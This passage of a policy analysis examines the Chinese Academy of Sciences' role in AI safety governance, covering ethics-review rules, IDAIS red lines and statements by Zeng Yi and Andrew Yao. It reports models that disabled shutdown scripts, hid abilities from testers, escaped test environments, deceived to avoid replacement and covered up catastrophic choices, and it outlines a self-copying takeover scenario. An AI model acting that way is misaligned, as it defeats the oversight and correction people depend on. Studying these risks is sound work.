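Academicians can also write consultation reports, which the Academy passes to the State Council. The best example of academicians' influence is a letter from March 1986, in which four members of the Academy's divisions urged Deng Xiaoping to keep up with foreign high technology. Deng approved, and the government set up the 863 Program, which funded work on "intelligent computers" at the Institute of Computing Technology. Sugon grew out of that work. No consultation report on AI safety is publicly known to have had a comparable effect.

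The Academy founded its Institute of Science and Development in 2016 as its main policy think tank. The institute is best known to the public for *Research Fronts*, a yearly survey of fast-moving scientific fields produced with the data company Clarivate. The survey can influence what the state funds, but it is hard to trace any AI rule to the institute.

The Academy's journal, the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*, publishes policy arguments by its scientists. In 2012, Li Guojie and Cheng Xueqi of the Institute of Computing Technology argued there that big data was a strategic field for national research. Three years later, the State Council issued a national action plan on big data. By then many people around the world were making the same argument, so the article may have had very little influence on the plan.

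CAS has its most direct institutional influence when it issues rules itself. It was one of ten bodies that issued China's general measures for ethics reviews in science and technology. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents, dates the Chinese text to September 2023 in its translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). CAS also co-issued the August 2025 draft of the AI rules, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. The final rules also have ten issuers, so CAS is probably one of them.

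### Ethics review under the 2026 rules

Ten government bodies adopted the AI ethics review rules on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and published them in early April. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that work on AI are responsible for reviewing their own projects and should have ethics committees. They can also pay an outside service centre to review a project, but the same centre may not then re-examine it, according to Digital Watch's *China sets trial ethics rules for AI science and technology activities*.

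Three kinds of project need a second opinion from outside experts. China Electronics News lists them as follows:

- systems that join people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

The institution's own committee, or a service centre, reviews the project first. The institution then applies to its local authority for the expert check, or to the relevant central department if it is a central state-owned company or belongs directly to a central body. The experts have 30 days to judge whether the first review followed the rules and reached a reasonable conclusion. The committee makes the final decision based on their opinion, and must normally review the project again at least every six months. If the risks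 change greatly, the process starts over.

For a CAS institute, the central department would presumably be the Academy itself, so the outside experts might still have close ties to the institute.

The categories also poorly suit research on loss of control. A popular chatbot would fall under public opinion, and a self-driving system under autonomous decisions. A laboratory experiment on an AI that improves itself, with no public users and no obvious physical danger, might need only the institute's own review. Effective review also depends on committees that know what to look for, and many are new. The industry ministry began a pilot programme in May 2026 in regions with national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

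CAS has separate rules for scientists who use AI in their work. In September 2024 it told its researchers to check and disclose AI-generated material and never to list an AI as an author. These rules concern research integrity and have little to do with whether an AI system is dangerous. The CAS Institute of Physics presented the new AI ethics rules to its staff as a compliance matter, reprinting them in its May 2026 bulletin on clean conduct after notices about holiday discipline and cases of official misconduct.

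### Political control and loss of control

Critics argue that much of what the Chinese government calls AI safety is really political control. According to CSET's summary, the draft ethics rules are meant to prevent harm to human life and to the "Communist Party-led social order". Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, makes the sharpest criticism. His main evidence is a standard for generative AI that took effect in November 2025. It requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it monthly, and guard against 31 risks. The first risks listed are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. A body involved in the drafting also helped write a set of sample questions in which advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power.

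Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Those of DeepSeek and Zhipu returned only statements praising the government's work in preserving minority cultures. Alibaba's recommended some programmes but also included praise for the government. The test was small, with only a few questions, but the result is what one would expect from the standard. The heavy weight on political safety in M3-SafetyBench is consistent with the same priorities.

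Chinese officials are also concerned about losing control of AI, contrary to what the criticism may imply. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, included a loss-of-control scenario in its first AI safety framework in 2024. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more concrete and covers models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers and broke out of test environments into real systems. The committee also warns that AI's self-improvement may outpace human foresight and control. Its proposed measures include technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which the Politburo had called for in 2025. According to The Straits Times, guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and call for users to keep the final say.

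Censorship alone seems unlikely to explain why officials wrote all this, since a model that disables its shutdown script doesn't threaten the Party's version of history. But some of it does serve purposes other than safety. The framework also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk and calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

The main difference is in enforcement. A company must register a public chatbot with the internet regulator and pass its tests before launch, so a chatbot that gave the wrong answer about Taiwan could not be launched. The 31 risks in the standard are mostly about content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and people's rights, and they do not include refusing to shut down. The safety framework is guidance, so a developer that ignored its pages on loss of control could still launch a model.

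## International statements, dialogues and expert bodies

Scientists with CAS ties have signed statements on loss of control of AI, with demands that go well beyond anything in Chinese law. Nearly all the signatures are from Zeng Yi, then on the staff of the Institute of Automation, and Andrew Yao, a CAS academician who works at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. In the table, IDAIS stands for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on public statements.

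| Statement | CAS employee | Academician employed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Letter calling for a pause, March 2023 | Zeng | None known |
| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | Zeng | None known |
| IDAIS-Oxford, October 2023 | Zeng | Yao |
| IDAIS-Beijing, March 2024 | Zeng | Yao |
| IDAIS-Venice, September 2024 | Zeng | Yao |
| IDAIS-Shanghai, July 2025 | None listed | Yao |
| Call to prohibit superintelligence, October 2025 | Zeng unconfirmed | Yao |
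| IDAIS-London, April 2026 | Zeng unconfirmed | Yao |

The pause letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records Zeng's signature, but tens of thousands of people signed, so other CAS employees may well have signed too. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its list of signatories gives Zeng's post at the Institute of Automation.

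The signatories of the 2025 call want superintelligence banned until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The organiser, the Future of Life Institute, lists Yao as a signatory. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also lists Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu. Zhang is an academician too, but of the Chinese Academy of Engineering rather than the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

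These signatures do not commit the Academy. Yao and Zeng both signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which includes a note that affiliations are for identification only and imply no institutional endorsement.

### What the dialogues ask for

Yao founded IDAIS in 2023 with Zhang, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum organises the dialogues and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

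The Beijing meeting of March 2024 produced the most concrete list of demands. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five red lines:

- **Replication and improvement:** no system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- **Power-seeking:** no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
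- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

The signatories want governments to register models and training runs above a certain size or ability. Developers would have to show, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines. International auditors would check each country's rules, and access to global markets would depend on passing. The signatories also ask developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

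Most of the lines limit what a system is able to do, which testers can examine before release. The line on power-seeking limits how a system behaves, so someone would have to watch it in use and decide how much influence is undue. Mathematical proof is also far from feasible for large language models, so in practice people would have to rely on tests, which a deceptive model might pass.

Later meetings tried to fill these gaps. In Venice, the signatories called for research into ways to check safety claims made by developers and states. Such checks matter because neither China nor the United States is likely to take the other's word that its companies are complying. In Shanghai, the signatories focused on evidence that models already deceive their developers, and called for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Zeng, Guan and colleagues have also written their own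 paper on red lines against existential risk.

By April 2026, the line on cyberattacks was at risk of being crossed. The London statement, which Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research reprinted in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), describes frontier systems capable of attacks that used to take specialists weeks. The signatories expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level attack capabilities within a year, and thought some damage was now likely. They wanted governments and developers to agree on capability levels that would trigger testing and delay a release, and to put these in a "legal compact" instead of relying on promises. Delays matter most for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall them after release. Such delays would affect many Chinese developers, who often publish their weights.

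Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that Yao signed but does not mention Zeng. Zeng is also missing from the Shanghai signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. His absence could mean disagreement, but a scheduling conflict would explain it equally well.

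### Andrew Yao and Zhang Bo on what makes AI dangerous

Yao's fullest account of catastrophic risk is a 2024 article in *Science*, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which he wrote with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. They argue that companies are racing to build systems that plan and act by themselves, though nobody knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intended. A system with the wrong goals could win people's trust, acquire money and computing power, and copy itself onto servers around the world, after which people might be unable to regain control.

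At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao described a wider range of dangers. He said AI would make existing data and network security problems much harder, could upset the structure of society, for instance through mass unemployment, and could threaten human survival.

In a 2025 study, researchers at the two institutions where Yao works, including Xu Wei, tested part of this by running 14,400 simulations of crises such as wars and pandemics with 12 leading models. Many of the models chose catastrophic actions without any malicious prompt and then tried to cover them up, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Models with stronger reasoning often behaved worse. The crises were only scenarios, as in ForesightSafety Bench, but Yao and his co-authors worry about this kind of behaviour.

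Zhang Bo (张钹), another CAS academician at Tsinghua, thinks the danger lies in how current AI works. In 2020 he and two colleagues divided the field into three generations. The first used knowledge, algorithms and computing power. People wrote down facts and rules, and the machine reasoned from them. The second, deep learning, replaced knowledge with data. Zhang argues that this made AI powerful but fragile and hard to explain. His favourite example is a photograph of a snowy mountain that a network classifies as a dog, with near-total confidence, after researchers add noise a person would barely notice.

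"Third-generation AI" would combine all four ingredients. A classifier that also had knowledge of what dogs look like, and could reason with it, might avoid labelling a mountain as a dog because a mountain has no legs. Zhang expects such systems to be safer, more reliable and easier to explain.

This is plausible for mistakes like the mountain-and-dog one, although the system would still need a neural network to find the legs, and an attacker could try to fool that network too. It is much less convincing as an answer to loss of control, because a system that reasons soundly from correct facts can still pursue a bad goal, probably more competently. Zhang Bo isn't on the signatory lists of the first four IDAIS meetings. Tian Tian, who runs RealAI, a company that grew out of Zhang's Tsinghua group, signed in Beijing and Shanghai.

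### Zeng Yi's warnings and his view of military AI

Zeng briefed the UN Security Council on 18 July 2023, at its first formal meeting on AI. He said that current AI systems process information without real understanding, so people should not trust them as responsible agents that can help make decisions. He also warned of human extinction in the short and long term. On the long-term risk, MIRI quotes him as saying that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind".

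In 2023 Zeng had mostly argued that AI understood too little for people to trust it with decisions. By January 2026 he also worried that it understood too much about its supervisors. In his *People's Daily* conversation about superintelligence that month, he cited research in which language models facing replacement used deception to preserve themselves, and hid misconduct when they recognised a test. He thought that even a small mismatch between a superintelligence's goals and human values could end in catastrophe, because its abilities would magnify the error.

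He repeated the warning in Washington on 30 April 2026, when he and Xue Lan of Tsinghua spoke at a public meeting chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), the four speakers agreed that uncontrollable AI was a plausible outcome and that current assessments might understate the risk. Xue proposed "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could work together on safety.

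At the World Peace Forum in Beijing that July, Zeng explained the short-term danger almost as he had in 2023, saying that people had not found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. According to Guancha, he argued that nobody will ever build an AI that is mathematically certain to be safe, so people should never let AI make their decisions. He thought people would lose control once they wanted to give up responsibility, beginning with AI agents.

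The premise does not support so strong a conclusion. Doctors and pilots are not mathematically safe either, and people still let them make decisions. Whether to let a system decide should depend on how often it fails, how bad the failures are and whether anyone can correct them. This would justify keeping people in charge of decisions that are dangerous or hard to reverse, which is a narrower rule than "never". Zeng's worry about responsibility is more convincing, because people who routinely approve an AI's choices may lose the ability to judge them.

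Zeng sounded more optimistic at Wuzhen in November, when he told Guangming that research had shown a model could be made very safe with no real loss of problem-solving ability. That may be true of current models and known hazards, and it is consistent with his view that perfect safety is impossible. But it is hard to see how anyone could already have shown it for superintelligence.

On military AI, Zeng told the Security Council that machines should not make life-and-death decisions and that human control of weapons must be effective and responsible. He also opposed automating diplomacy because AI might pick up human habits such as cheating and distrust and make them worse. He suggested that the Council set up a working group on AI for peace and security.

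The Chinese government's position is narrower than Zeng's. In a 2022 paper to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate and able to evolve by themselves. A weapon that chose its own targets but had an off switch would not fit that description, although it would break Zeng's rule. His rule also has a weakness, because an officer who has five seconds to approve a machine's recommendation has only nominal control.

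### Seats on expert bodies

Zeng and Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law were the two Chinese members of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. The Secretary-General appointed its 39 members in October 2023 to serve in a personal capacity, and they delivered their final report in September 2024. Some biographies still list the seat, although the body has finished its work.

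One of its recommendations led to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly decided to establish in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, with no more than two from any country. The Chinese members are Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud and an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Neither works for CAS, so CAS no longer has a staff member in the UN's main expert group on AI, as it did when Zeng served.

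The panel's members assess the evidence and publish a yearly report, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. They can influence which risks governments take seriously, but they cannot make rules or inspect companies.

Zeng was earlier one of 24 experts who wrote the first draft of the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2020 for UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. Governments then negotiated the text, and all 193 member states, including China, adopted it in 2021. It rules out using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but it is advisory and has no penalties. Zeng also belonged to the World Health Organization's expert group on AI in health, whose guidance is also advisory.

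Zeng held China's seat on the International AI Safety Report's panel of government-nominated experts for the first full edition in January 2025. It is unconfirmed whether he kept the seat for the 2026 edition, on which Yao was a senior adviser. Panel members comment on drafts, but the writers, led by Bengio, decide what goes in. The report makes no policy recommendations. Stephen Clare, a lead writer, told China Daily that the original idea was to build "a shared evidence base" for decisions about AI.

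### Cambridge and the World Internet Conference

Zeng's longest-running foreign collaboration is with the University of Cambridge. In 2020 he, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues published *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*. They argued that mistrust and misunderstanding between East Asia and the West often do more damage than real disagreement about values, and that people can agree on a practical rule for different reasons. For example, a Confucian and a liberal might both want a medical AI tested before use without agreeing on what makes a good life. Zeng and his colleagues recommended translating more documents, exchanging researchers and working on shared problems.

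But some conflicts do not come from misunderstanding. An official who wants a chatbot to suppress criticism of the government and a user who wants an honest answer may understand each other perfectly. The argument is strongest for dangers that both sides want to avoid, such as losing control of an AI.

In 2025 Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh launched an international research network on AI development and governance (AIR Net, 2025). They launched it at the general conference of the Alliance of International Science Organizations, which CAS helped to found for countries in China's Belt and Road programme. The same year they co-led the World Internet Conference report on a global framework for AI safety, which proposes a system centred on the United Nations. It reports that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, though some of that growth must come from journalists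 paying more attention to AI.

The report also criticises export controls as a "zero-sum game mindset" and uses the official slogan of a community with a shared future for humankind. None of the 14 members of its writing group came from Cambridge. The foreign co-lead makes the report more international than most Chinese policy documents, but its diplomatic position is close to Beijing's.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

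The Institute of Automation became a founding member of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which was launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Concordia AI lists seven other founders: Tsinghua, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and two think tanks tied to the industry ministry. Xue Lan presented the network as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

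In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that the institute's main job was to represent China abroad, and that it also advised the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test frontier models, and it showed few signs of taking on domestic work. Its leaders had credibly claimed government support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear.

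Most of the network's resources belong to its members. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, which supplies many of its experts. Singer and colleagues name Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and one of the think tanks as members that had done substantial work on safety evaluation. They do not name the Institute of Automation, though the ForesightSafety Bench of 2026 would now strengthen its case for inclusion.

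CAS therefore participates in this network, with Tsinghua at the centre. Shanghai AI Lab also matters because it co-hosted the 2025 IDAIS meeting. Qiao Yu, one of the lab's leading scientists, was a professor at the CAS institute in Shenzhen for many years, so the Academy has some influence at the lab through people it trained or employed.

### Statements that bind nobody

The obvious objection to these statements and dialogues is that they are not binding. There are no IDAIS audits that a country could lose market access for failing. Zhang Peng signed the Beijing red lines and the call to prohibit superintelligence while running Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer that competes at the frontier. Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants a place in global discussions, and note that its immediate priority is economic growth. On this view, dialogues let governments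 and companies look responsible without giving up much.

Defenders reply that officials cannot regulate a danger they have never heard of. Ya-Qin Zhang said in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as references for policy, but he co-founded the dialogues and is not a neutral source. Better evidence comes from a Chinese security journal, in which experts at the state-backed Zhongguancun Laboratory quoted the Venice meeting when they explained China's first AI safety framework. This shows that people close to the government read the statement, but because the framework already existed, it does not show whether the statement changed any rule.

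Shared technical work is easier to demonstrate. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which resulted from a second international meeting in May, updated the previous year's list of priorities to cover developments such as more capable AI agents. Researchers can use the list without waiting for a treaty.

The value of these dialogues and statements depends on why governments fail to cooperate. Meetings like these can help if governments misjudge the risks or each other's intentions, but another statement will not stop governments that understand the danger and still prefer to race. The evidence so far supports a modest version of the defenders' case. The dialogues have spread concepts such as red lines and loss of control, but there is little sign that they have made any developer delay a model.

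At Wuzhen in November 2026, Zeng proposed that countries notify one another of AI safety incidents, so that the same failure does not recur in one country after another while each builds its own safeguards from scratch. The proposal would be a useful test of governments' willingness to cooperate. It would require much less of them than a ban on superintelligence, but they would have to admit their failures to rivals.
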